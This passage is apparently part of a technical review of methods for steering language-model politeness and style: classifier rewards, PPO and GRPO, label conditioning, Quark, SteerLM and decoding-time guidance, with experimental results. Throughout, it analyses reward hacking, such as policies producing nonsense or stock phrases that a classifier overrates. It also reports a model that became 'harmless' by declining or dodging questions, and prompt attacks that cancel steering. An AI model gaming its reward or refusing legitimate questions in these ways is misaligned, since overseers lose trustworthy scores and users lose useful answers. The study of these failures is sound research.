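| 0.50 to 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10 |

Wang and colleagues use the last row to criticise log-odds. People would hardly notice the difference between two such replies, and the classifier probably can't measure it reliably, yet log-odds makes the better-scoring one ten times as likely relative to the other. The first row shows a weakness of the plain probability. When a policy's replies are nearly all rude, an improvement from terrible to merely bad barely raises the reward, so the policy has little to learn from. The log-probability rewards that improvement strongly and still levels off for replies that already score high.

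Experiments show both sides of the trade. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained Llama 2 to write in two styles at once, with a classifier for each. For text that was meant to be negative and informal, they compared several rewards:

| Reward | Texts in both styles | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.5% | 77 |
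| Raw classifier output (logit) | 52.7% | 99 |
| +1 if the score is at least 0.5, otherwise −1 | 56.8% | 32 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and high values often mean awkward writing. The logit, the raw output from which a classifier computes its probabilities, is unbounded like the log-odds. Using the logit as the reward gave more control over style than using the probability, but the text was less fluent. The researchers noticed that the logit often led to highly repetitive output when the KL coefficient was badly set. The percentages in every row may be too high, because they come from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. The probability may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers searched the same range of starting KL coefficients for every reward, and a given coefficient restrains training more when the reward is bounded.

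The pass-or-fail reward did best of these three, and it caps amplification most strictly, since a reply gains nothing by scoring above 0.5. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that without a KL penalty, repeating one stock reply that passes scores as well as giving varied replies that pass. With a small penalty, the ideal policy is the reference model with the failing replies removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. But a real network can't match that ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering the penalty's weight, β, then tends to push the network towards a handful of safe replies.

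The case for bounded rewards extends to reward models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared each reply's score with the scores of replies from the reference model, and passed the difference through a function that levels off at 1. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with both the raw and the bounded reward, and had a larger model judge the results against the model they started from. After one pass through the training data, the model trained with the bounded reward won about 71% of comparisons, adjusted for length, while the one trained with the raw reward won 0.1%. A limit alone wasn't enough, since the model won no comparisons when the researchers instead clipped scores to a band around their running average, perhaps because the band moved up as the scores did.

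### PPO and GRPO

Developers now rarely use the plain update that Niu and Bansal used. The two common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Ziegler and colleagues used, and its variant GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Both still sample replies, score them, subtract a baseline and adjust word probabilities.

PPO replaces the fixed baseline with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in a reply. In a typical set-up, such as that of Fu and colleagues, the classifier's score arrives at the last word, while the algorithm charges the KL penalty word by word. The difference between what follows and what the critic predicted is the advantage, A. PPO then maximises

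min( q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where q is a word's new probability divided by its probability when the policy produced it, and clip keeps q within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, the value Fu and colleagues used, a word that had a probability of 20% gains nothing further from its advantage once it reaches 24%. This lets the algorithm reuse each batch of replies several times without lurching too far. The limit applies only within a batch, however. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so over a whole run the policy can still move a long way.

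GRPO samples several replies to the same line and uses their average score as the baseline, so it needs no critic. Suppose five replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the last reply is 0.4 above it. The standard version then divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, about 0.23, which gives an advantage of about 1.75.

Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the protection from a bounded reward. Suppose that later in training the five replies score 0.95, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97. The best is only 0.01 above the average, but the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.006, so its advantage is still about 1.6. A difference too small to notice produces almost as strong an update as the gap between a neutral reply and a very polite one. Fu and colleagues found that bounding the reward helped less with GRPO than with PPO. They attribute this to GRPO having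 no critic for large rewards to destabilise, but the rescaling may also contribute.

Some developers who use GRPO also drop the KL penalty. Dymetman notes that they argue it is needlessly cautious when a model is learning long chains of reasoning. In that work a program usually checks the final answer, so nonsense is less likely to score highly. A politeness classifier is much easier to fool, and without the KL penalty or a term like L_ML, nothing in the objective favours replies that make sense.

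## Conditioning on a style label, or applying the classifier at generation time

Label-fine-tuning, as Niu and Bansal call their method of training on labelled replies, has five steps:

1. The classifier scores every reply in the film scripts.
2. The developer adds a politeness label to the model's vocabulary. Like any word, the label has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model and that training adjusts.
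3. The developer puts the label in front of each line of dialogue and multiplies its embedding by the score of the scriptwriter's reply to that line.
4. The model trains on the film replies as usual.
5. To generate a reply, the developer chooses the multiplier. Values from 0.5 to 1 request politeness, and values from 0 to 0.5 request rudeness.

The loss is the earlier L_ML with one more input, the reply's own score s(y*):

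L = −Σ log p(y*_t | y*_1 … y*_{t−1}, x, s(y*))

For example, a greeting that ends "how are you?" scored 0.89, so the model received 89% of the politeness embedding when training on it. For "then she's a liar", which scored 0.04, it received almost none. A multiplier of 0 reduces the embedding to zero, so the model in effect learns to write rudely when the embedding is zero.

An earlier version used three separate labels (polite, neutral and rude) instead of a multiplier. Every score between 0.2 and 0.8 counted as neutral, so a reply at 0.25 got the same label as one at 0.75. Human raters found less difference between this version's neutral and rude replies.

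A single model conditioned on a label covers the whole range of politeness, while the reward method needs a second training run, with the sign of the reward flipped, to produce rudeness. Niu and Bansal consider the label method's training shallower because the classifier never scores the model's own replies. They suggested that later work combine the two methods by putting various labels in front of each input line and rewarding replies that match the label.

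### From German pronouns to SteerLM

Translation researchers were already using labels of this kind. The English "you" can be the familiar "du" or the polite "Sie" in German, so a translation program has to guess. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user choose. They used grammatical rules to find 0.48 million polite and 1.09 million informal German sentences among 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. They then added a label to the end of the matching English sentence to show the model which form the German used.

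They labelled only half of these sentences, so that the model would also work without a label. They also put a random label on half of the neutral sentences, which address nobody, to teach the model to ignore the label where it is irrelevant. They then translated 2,000 new sentences containing "you" and sorted the results with the same rules:

| Label | Polite | Informal | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
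| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 |
| Polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 |
| Informal | 28 | 1,831 | 141 |

With the polite label, "Give me the telephone!" became "Geben Sie mir das Telefon!" instead of "Gib mir das Telefon!". But "You foolish boy" stayed informal whatever the label, because the rest of the sentence so strongly favored an informal translation. The model had learned when to ignore the label, since a random sample of subtitles had almost the same number of neutral translations with the polite label (1,386) as without a label (1,385).

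In Niu and Bansal's method, each film reply carries its own score, and there are no random labels. The model therefore rarely, if ever, trains on a plain answer with a high score, so it has little opportunity to learn to ignore a request for politeness when someone only asks for a name.

*CTRL* (2019) extended labels to a general language model by training it on text that began with a control code. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). One code marks reviews, and adding a high or low rating after it leads the model to write praise or complaint. Such codes need no classifier, but they cover only distinctions already recorded in the sources of the text.

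SteerLM, a 2023 method for training assistants, returned to using a classifier. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes how an attribute prediction model scores a collection of replies, and the language model then trains on those replies with their scores as labels. In later work the attributes were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The training does not check whether the model's own replies match the scores a user requests.

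### The link between labels and rewards

Suppose a developer wants the replies that the reference model would give, restricted to the polite ones. Bayes' rule supplies their probabilities:

p(y|x, polite) = p(y|x) · p(polite|x, y) / p(polite|x)

The first factor is the reference model's probability for the reply, and the second is the politeness score. The denominator is the same for every reply to x and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the log-probability reward described earlier, the best policy is proportional to p(y|x) · p(polite|x, y)^(1/β), which is the same formula when β = 1. In that case, a model trained perfectly with labels and one trained perfectly with the reward would give each reply the same probability.

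A smaller β counts the classifier's verdict more than once. At β = 0.5 the formula multiplies by the score twice, as if a second judge had independently agreed with the first. But both verdicts come from the same classifier, so its mistakes count twice as well. The table applies this to the earlier example of a plain, a courteous and a nonsensical reply, with politeness scores of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.9997:

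| β | Times the score counts | Plain | Courteous | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 57% | 43% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 43% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.8% | 98% | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | 50 | under 0.1% | 35% | 65% |

Counting the verdict once is safe but changes little. Nonsense overtakes the courteous reply only when the score counts about 45 times.

Bayes' rule also limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. The KL divergence of the restricted replies from that model is the average of ln p(polite|x, y) minus ln p(polite|x). The first term is never positive, so the divergence can't exceed ln[1/p(polite|x)]. Niu and Bansal's dialogue model had an average politeness score of 0.49 before politeness training, and for a line with that average the limit is 0.71 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed the policies they trained with a reward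 to diverge by 6 to 10 nats.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, built a second version of SteerLM around this formula. The first SteerLM model wrote ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts, and each reply received the weight

w = p(a|x, y) · p(y|x) / q(y|a, x)

where a stands for the requested attribute scores, p(y|x) comes from a model trained without labels, and q is the probability under the model that wrote the reply. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that this model writes some replies more often than others. Training then raises the probability of replies whose share under the current model is smaller than their weight calls for, and lowers the rest. The researchers ran this procedure twice.

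They compared the result with reinforcement learning (PPO), starting from Llama 3 70B and using the same scoring model. Higher is better on all four benchmarks:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 0.563 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 0.591 |

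SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, which tests instructions with several requirements, but the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep. It scored no higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the other three benchmarks. All four benchmarks measure the quality of replies, not how closely they match the requested attributes.

### Quark: labelling the model's own replies

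Label-fine-tuning needs existing text in the desired style. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, removed this requirement by having the model write its own training data. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a classifier scores them.
2. A program sorts all the continuations by score and divides them into equal groups, usually five, each with its own label.
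3. The model trains on every group with its label in front, under a KL penalty for leaving the original model.

In the next round, the model writes new text with the top label in front. Quark uses the classifier to score the model's own text, as in reinforcement learning. But it needs no critic, because the model learns only by imitating labelled examples, as in label fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic. The score came from the Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. They generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The share fell from 52% to 3.5% with Quark and to 4.4% with PPO. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO. However, Perspective was used for both the reward and the test. When people compared continuations from the two methods, they judged Quark's less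 toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On a second set of prompts, written for stories, the figures were 15% for Quark and 8% for PPO.

The low labels help keep the text fluent and varied. Training on the top fifth alone cut the toxic share further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the ratio of distinct word pairs to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43. With all five labels, the model learns from its worse continuations without producing similar text when given the top label. A developer can delete the embeddings of the low labels before releasing the model so that users can't ask for toxic text by label.

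*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) replaced Quark's arbitrary labels with words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.8% with Quark's labels to 0.4%, perhaps because the model had already learned roughly what the words meant.

### Can a model exploit a label?

Labels don't necessarily rule out exploitation, even though label-fine-tuning never searches for text that fools the classifier. A phrase that the classifier scores too highly is no more common in the training data than it was in the scripts.

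But the top label concentrates the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 2% of film replies are very courteous and score above 0.95, while another 0.5% score above 0.95 by mistake. These mistakes are rare in the scripts, but they make up a fifth of the examples from which the model learns what a top score means. Requesting a score near 1 is also stricter than the Bayesian ideal, which conditions only on the reply being polite. In the example with three replies, only the nonsense reply scores above 0.99, so a model that followed this request perfectly would produce only that reply.

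Users can also set the multiplier outside the range of the training data. Scores stop at 1, but the embedding can be multiplied by 1.5 or 3, and the reply then depends on how the network extrapolates. Even values inside the range can be too rare to work well. The first SteerLM requested 4 out of 4 for complexity and verbosity by default, but Wang, Dong and colleagues got better replies by requesting 2. In their rated data, complexity averaged 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the model had trained on very few examples rated 4.

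Methods that label the model's own replies reintroduce the search for high-scoring replies. If each round of Quark reproduced only the top fifth of the previous round's text, it would move the policy by ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and six rounds would move it nearly 10 nats from the original model. Quark moves more slowly because it keeps old samples and has a KL penalty, but the labels themselves don't limit how far the policy moves. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that, on the toxicity task, the penalty was important for keeping the model from scoring as harmless by writing gibberish.

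They also trained a model to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site, using a reward model to score the summaries. Quark's summaries scored 3.52 on average and PPO's 3.38, but GPT-4 chose Quark's in only 36% of comparisons. The version with labels in words, such as "Excellent" and "Horrible", scored 3.58 and tied with PPO in GPT-4's comparisons. GPT-4 tends to favour longer summaries, and PPO's were longer, but length can't be the whole explanation, since the version that tied wrote the shortest of the three. Quark had apparently learned something that raised its reward model scores without making GPT-4 more likely to choose its summaries. Quark used about a sixth as many training prompts as PPO, however.

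A third experiment used SteerLM's numerical labels, adapted to request replies that were both harmless and helpful. The model became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for instance by declining to answer or answering a different question.

Labels don't fully separate styles either. All the labels share one network, so a habit the model learns under one label can appear under another. Similarly, the goblin metaphors of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality spread to replies that didn't use that personality.

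### Labels from the start of training

A label competes with everything else in the model's input. If f stands for the style of the coming text, an ordinary language model predicts each word as

p(next word | context) = Σ p(next word | context, f) · p(f | context), summing over styles f

Without a style label, the model has to infer the style from the context, so whoever writes the context can shift the inference. A few hostile messages from a user may make a hostile reply more likely. Giving the model f as a separate input removes the need to guess. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Korbak and colleagues had done so in 2023 with two labels, good and bad.

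Castillo and colleagues used 844 labels derived from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns, many of which correspond to a topic or a manner of writing. Each stretch of about 256 tokens (words or parts of words) carried labels for patterns that were present and patterns that were absent. A separate network read the labels, and the network that produced text could use its output but not change it. The researchers also spliced unrelated documents together, which made the labels more useful for predicting the next text relative to the text that came before.

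They tested the resulting model, Mancelle-3B, by requesting 100 concepts and having a language model rate how strongly each appeared, from 0 to 2. They then attacked 50 of the concepts by adding text to the user's instruction that was meant to cancel the request. One attack used a language model to propose and refine the text, and another trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. They mainly compared Mancelle-3B with the similarly sized Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on the same steered conversations with either an instruction or SteerLM-style labels in the prompt.

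| Model and method of steering | Concept score kept after refined attacks | Concepts broken by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels derived from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, labels derived from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on SteerLM-style labels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

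Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, two stronger assistants steered by a prompt alone, kept only 26% and 19% of their concept scores after the refined attacks. Without an attack, though, prompting them worked about as well as Mancelle's labels and gave better overall quality, and the Pythia model trained on instructions followed requests more strongly than Mancelle did. The advantage of early labels is therefore their resistance to attacks. The cleanest evidence comes from two 400-million-parameter models with the same data and training recipe. After attacks on the input, the model with separate labels still scored 1.25 to 1.50 for the requested concept, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

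Mancelle-3B answered 35.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 38.6% for Pythia. The researchers attribute the gap to training on the same text nearly ten times, which they did because labelling takes a lot of compute. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining. The protection is also limited, since an attacker who can write directly into the model's internal layers can remove most of the steering. The results are averages over many concepts, so how well politeness would hold up is unknown.

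### Guidance during generation

A developer who can't retrain the model can still filter its replies by drawing one, accepting it with a probability equal to its politeness score, and drawing again if it is rejected. The accepted replies follow p(y|x, polite) exactly, and a model whose replies have an average score of 0.49 needs about two draws per accepted reply. Keeping the highest-scoring of many samples instead raises the score further, but favours replies that the classifier scores too highly, much as a small β does.

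Other methods intervene at every word. Niu and Bansal's fused model is the average, described earlier, of the dialogue model and a polite one:

p_t = α p_t(dialogue) + (1 − α) p_t(polite), with α = 0.5

Averaging the two models' probabilities lets in words that don't fit. Suppose the reply so far is "The shop closes at". The dialogue model gives "nine" 80% and "your" 0%. The polite model, which doesn't receive the conversation as input, gives "nine" 2% and "your" 30%. The average gives "your" 15%, whereas it would have stayed at zero if the program had multiplied the two probabilities. This helps explain why human raters found the fused model's replies less relevant.

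Bayes' rule leads to multiplication. For a possible next word v,

p(v | text so far, polite) ∝ p(v | text so far) · p(polite | text so far, v)

The second factor is the chance that the finished reply will be polite if it continues with v. An ordinary politeness classifier may misjudge unfinished sentences, so FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on unfinished text.

GeDi, from the same year, obtains the factor from a small language model trained with control codes. Suppose this model gives "sorry" a probability of 6% with the polite code and 2% with the rude one. If both styles were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the polite style given "sorry" is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. For "no", with the figures reversed, it is 0.25. If the main model gave "no" 30% and "sorry" 10%, multiplying by these factors makes the two words equally likely. DExperts instead compares two separately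 trained models, one for the wanted style and one for the unwanted, and promotes words that are more likely under the first.

*Plug and Play Language Models* steers style by adjusting the main model's internal activity rather than reweighting words directly. At each step, it computes how a change in that activity would affect a score from a style classifier or a list of style words, then nudges the activity in the direction that raises the score. The main model's weights don't change.

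Lu and colleagues compared these methods with Quark on a task that required GPT-2 to continue negative prompts in a positive tone:

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0% | 11 |
| Plug and Play | 9% | 142 |
| CTRL | 19% | 44 |
| GeDi | 27% | 58 |
| DExperts | 36% | 26 |
| PPO | 43% | 15 |
| Quark | 47% | 15 |

PPO and Quark, which retrained the model against the classifier, were more effective and produced more fluent text. The comparison somewhat favors them because the same classifier was used to train them and score the results, but that does not explain their lower perplexity.

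*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests a much simpler method, called SWAI, on politeness. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in polite, neutral and impolite requests from Wikipedia, and uses the counts to score how strongly the token marks each class. At every step of generation, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, picks the 50 with the highest scores for the requested class, and adds 1.5 to their logits (the model's raw scores). This multiplies their odds against the other tokens by e^1.5, or about 4.5. For example, if a favoured token has a probability of 20% and the only alternative has 80%, the favoured token rises to about 53%.

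The researchers had two Llama models rewrite requests as polite, neutral or impolite, and GPT-4o judged which of the three each result was:

| Method | Accuracy, 8B model | Perplexity, 8B model | Accuracy, 1B model | Perplexity, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 56.7% | 19 | 49.5% | 39 |
| GeDi | 22.1% | 52 | 15.6% | 65 |
| DExperts | 68.8% | 16 | 71.4% | 22 |
| SWAI | 77.2% | 26 | 79.2% | 32 |

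SWAI had the highest accuracy with both models and required no training. The choice of tokens matters, because shuffling the scores among tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 36 points. But the comparison with prompting is weak evidence about current assistants, since both models were base models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. GeDi scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common classes, so it was probably a poor fit for the task.

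A bigger worry is the judge, GPT-4o, which An and colleagues told to look for greetings, gratitude, apologies and "please". The tokens with high polite scores include "Hi", "Thanks", "sorry" and "please", so the method adds the same words the judge was told to look for. The test didn't measure whether the rewritten request kept its meaning, and human raters checked only a separate experiment on reading level. The token scores also reflect quirks of their source. "Map" and "maps" count as polite, and fragments of web markup such as "url" count as neutral.

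SWAI also applies the same push toward polite words at every step, however polite the reply already is. Before the probabilities are rescaled, three favoured words multiply a reply's odds by about 90. In the Bayesian formula, the push fades once a reply is plainly courteous, because another "thanks" barely changes the chance that it is polite. An and colleagues varied the strength of the push only for reading level, where accuracy rose from 65% with a bias of 1.0 to 85% with 1.5, then fell as a stronger bias favoured typical words over words that fitted the sentence.

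## What experiments on politeness control found

Niu and Bansal compared six systems on the same 300 conversations from film scripts. Four generate replies: the base dialogue model, the fused model, label-fine-tuning, and the model trained with the politeness reward, which they call Polite-RL. The remaining two select existing sentences. One searches the polite film replies for the closest match to the conversation, and the other picks from ten stock sentences, such as "thanks.", "no problem." and "can you clarify?".

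Two US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each reply. They saw the conversation and all six replies, which were in random order and didn't show the systems' names. They scored politeness from 1 (rude) to 5 (polite), and dialogue quality, meaning relevance and coherence, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The last column gives the classifier's average politeness score.

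| System | Politeness, human raters | Quality, human raters | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Fused model | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Label-fine-tuning | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Polite-RL | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Retrieval from film replies | 3.57 | 3.15 | 0.88 |
| Ten stock sentences | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

Label-fine-tuning and Polite-RL were both significantly more polite than the base model (p < 0.01), and the gap of 0.13 between them was not significant. The effect was moderate. Polite-RL moved the average reply from almost neutral to about halfway between neutral (3) and slightly polite (4) on the raters' scale. Neither method changed quality significantly. Polite-RL scored only 0.12 higher than the base model, so there is no good evidence that the reward improved the dialogue.

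The fused model's quality fell significantly, and its gain in politeness could be due to chance. The two selection programs were not significantly more polite than label-fine-tuning, and their quality was significantly lower than that of the base model, label-fine-tuning and Polite-RL.

Individual ratings were noisy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for politeness and 0.35 for quality. Merging the two lowest ratings into one category and the two highest into another raised it to 0.55 and 0.42. Averaging 600 ratings for each figure in the table removes much of this noise, but differences of a tenth of a point still mean little.

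Niu and Bansal also measure balance by the gap between each system's politeness and quality scores, and Polite-RL has the smallest gap, at 0.04. This measure isn't useful, because a system that scored only 1 on both scales would have a gap of zero, the best possible result.

### The classifier's favourite replies

The ten stock sentences got the highest score from the classifier and the lowest quality rating from people. The sentences are fluent and polite, but they seldom respond to what the other character said. In one published example, a character asks another whether he is "a total lying, scumsucking pig". The stock reply was "no problem." The program that searches film replies did no better. It returned a question about what something would "total out at", apparently because both lines contain the word "total". Label-fine-tuning produced "i don't think so, sir", which is polite and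 also answers the question.

The stock sentences score 0.21 higher than label-fine-tuning on the classifier, but human ratings of their politeness are only 0.03 higher, and conversation quality is 0.40 lower. At this end of the scale, a higher classifier score did not come with a noticeable gain in politeness.

The stock sentences may have scored 0.93 partly because the classifier had seen them in training. Niu and Bansal took them from polite requests in the Stanford corpus, and they had trained the final version of the classifier on that whole corpus. A policy could still learn to produce such sentences. With the baseline of 0.5, a policy that always answered from the list would earn an average reward of 0.43, against 0.11 for Polite-RL, so the reward alone would favour the system with the worst dialogue. Polite-RL also had to keep imitating the film replies, which probably kept it from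 answering this way.

Niu and Bansal found a correlation of 0.827 between the classifier's average scores and the human politeness ratings, and took this as a sign that the classifier agrees reasonably well with people. The correlation is calculated from just six systems, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.98. Leaving out the base model lowers it to 0.70. Across the same six systems, the classifier's score has a correlation of −0.62 with dialogue quality, but with so few systems that could easily be chance.

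The averages also hide disagreements between the classifier and human raters that matter for training. Polite-RL and the fused model have the same classifier score, yet people rated Polite-RL 0.27 points more polite. The classifier scored the retrieved film replies as much more polite than those from label-fine-tuning, but people rated them slightly less polite.

### How far the label controls politeness

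In a separate test on 300 conversations, raters compared replies from one model, fine-tuned with a politeness label, at three settings of that label. Niu and Bansal had earlier tested the version with three distinct labels.

| Requested style | Continuous label | Three separate labels | Classifier's score, continuous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (1.0) | 3.70 | 3.52 | 0.72 |
| Neutral (0.5) | 3.15 | 3.09 | 0.48 |
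| Rude (0.0) | 1.19 | 2.93 | 0.25 |

The continuous label gave much better control than separate labels, mostly at the rude end. Each step was significant with the continuous label (p < 0.01), while the "rude" replies produced with separate labels were nearly neutral.

The classifier's score fell by about the same amount from polite to neutral as from neutral to rude, but the human rating fell by 0.55 in the first step and 1.96 in the second. A developer who offers users a politeness slider therefore can't assume that moving it by equal amounts will change perceived politeness equally.

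The rating of 1.19 is surprisingly low. To reach that average, at least 81% of the ratings must have been 1, the lowest possible. Yet the classifier gave the same replies an average of 0.25, above the threshold of 0.2 that Niu and Bansal used for rude film lines, and they had kept the models from learning roughly ten of the most offensive swear words. People may rate curt replies as ruder than the classifier does. Still, the 1.19 figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

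### Compliments to the wrong person

Some replies were polite but did not fit the conversation. In one example, the previous line is a stage direction in which a man's lips twist into an unaccustomed smile. Polite-RL replied "your lips are so beautiful", and label-fine-tuning replied "your lips are well". Niu and Bansal point out that both replies compliment the wrong person, since the lips belong to someone else. They suggest giving future models information about who the speakers are.

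The classifier takes only the reply as input, so the reward doesn't discourage this mistake. In another example, a character says "pretty song" and Polite-RL answers "you sound like a goddess", while label-fine-tuning answers "i love this song". Two of the four Polite-RL replies that Niu and Bansal published are lavish compliments. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, and the study did not count how often such compliments occurred.

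### Limits of the 2018 comparison

The results support only the narrow conclusion that, at one setting of the style weight, the reward made a small dialogue model more polite without a detectable loss of quality. The models were LSTMs, a type of network that current language models don't use. They made many mistakes even without politeness training, so slight damage from the reward would have been hard to notice.

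Training also raised the classifier's score only modestly. Polite-RL's average rose from 0.49 to 0.61, while label-fine-tuning reached 0.72 without training on the score of its own replies. Niu and Bansal report results for only one style weight, λ = 2, so their good result doesn't show where quality begins to fall or whether the method is safe at higher weights.

The study also scored the finished replies with the classifier that had supplied the reward, so Polite-RL's score would have risen even if it had learned to exploit a flaw in the classifier. The human ratings don't have this weakness, but each covers only one conversation. A policy that paid the same compliment in dozens of conversations could still get good ratings in each, and the study did not measure variety.

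### Later systems with a politeness reward

Several later systems use politeness classifiers as rewards for practical tasks, usually as one term among several. Firdaus, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *PoliSe*, trained a model to turn plain customer-service replies into polite ones that suit the customer's mood. An angry customer should get an apology, for example, and a happy one thanks. The reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

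R = 0.34 × overlap with the human reply + 0.33 × match with the customer's sentiment + 0.33 × politeness

The politeness classifier was a BERT model (a pretrained language network) trained on the Stanford corpus, where it reached 92% accuracy. Firdaus and colleagues used the self-critical baseline that Niu and Bansal had rejected.

Human raters judged that the level of politeness suited the conversation in 65% of replies from the network without rewards or sentiment information, 71% with the rewards, and 75% for the full system. Ratings of relevance rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.17 out of 5. When Firdaus and colleagues retrained Polite-RL on the same data, it reached only 61%, lower than their own network without any reward. Evidently, a stronger network and polite human replies to imitate can help more than a politeness reward.

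The remaining errors resemble those of 2018. One reply greeted a customer and offered help but didn't mention the new update the customer was worried about. Another thanked an unhappy customer and added "we love it", because the system had misread the customer's mood. A third kept repeating the word "info".

Mishra, Firdaus and Ekbal (2023), in *GenPADS*, used the reward to choose what an assistant does next in seven kinds of task, such as finding a flight or ordering food. The policy selects one of 10 or 12 prepared actions, and a separate network rewords it. Completing the task earns 20 points and failing loses 10. In the comparison system, an ordinary turn loses 1 point. In the politeness version, a polite request loses 0.5 points and an impolite one loses 1, or 2 if the user's answer is unusable. Repeating a request loses 2.5.

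Averaged over the seven tasks, the share of polite actions rose from 71% to 91%, and the share of completed tasks from 72% to 83%. The improvement in task completion is weak evidence of how real customers would respond, because the researchers programmed the simulated user to give unusable answers to 20% of impolite requests but only 10% of polite ones. They also tried larger and smaller penalties, which is the closest any of these studies came to varying the pressure. Larger penalties led to fewer completed tasks, and smaller ones to longer conversations.

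Choosing from prepared actions is safer in one respect: the policy can still favour an action that the classifier overrates, but it can't generate a strange new phrase that gets a high score. This method is less flexible, since somebody has to prepare the actions for every task.

Two systems from 2023 provide counselling. For the first, described in *Help Me Heal*, Mishra, Priya and Ekbal (2023) trained GPT-2, an early general language model, to advise victims of crime. They used five rewards, for choice of counselling strategy, politeness, empathy, coherence and avoiding repetition, and gave politeness a weight of 0.2. The politeness term is meant to penalise a generated reply whose politeness doesn't match that of a human counsellor's reply. As printed, however, the formula sums the classifier's probabilities over all the politeness labels, which always gives 1, so the term would be the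 same for every generated reply. The researchers presumably meant to leave the correct label out of the sum.

The second counselling system, PAL, adjusts its politeness to the client's emotion. In *PAL to Lend a Helping Hand*, Mishra, Priya and Ekbal (2023) combined eight rewards, six for politeness and empathy and two for coherence and variety. They tested PAL on conversations with crime victims and on counselling about habits such as smoking.

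The table compares each system with a version that had no politeness reward. In every case except GenPADS, that version had no rewards at all. All human ratings except PoliSe's are out of 5.

| System | Politeness by classifier | Politeness by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Polite-RL | 0.49 → 0.61 | 3.11 → 3.50 |
| PoliSe, rewards only | 0.70 → 0.74 | 65% → 71% suitable |
| GenPADS | 71% → 91% | 3.18 → 4.08 |
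| *Help Me Heal* | 90.1% → 92.5% | 3.96 → 4.41 |
| PAL, crime victims | 67.8% → 71.6% | 3.30 → 3.85 |
| PAL, habits | 61.5% → 65.8% | 2.63 → 2.92 |

People judged the rewarded version more polite every time, which is decent evidence that such rewards work. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the politeness reward, because other rewards changed along with it in all the later systems. The best clue comes from PAL, where a version with only the coherence and variety rewards scored 69.5% on the crime conversations and 63.9% on those about habits. Roughly half of the gain measured by the classifier therefore appeared without any reward for politeness or empathy.

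PAL's classifier scores, which measure how often a reply has the right level of politeness, call for particular caution because the classifier is correct only 69% of the time on the conversations about habits. After a client gave three or four short answers such as "Yes" or "I don't know", PAL could go off topic or repeat itself, and it sometimes asked too many questions.

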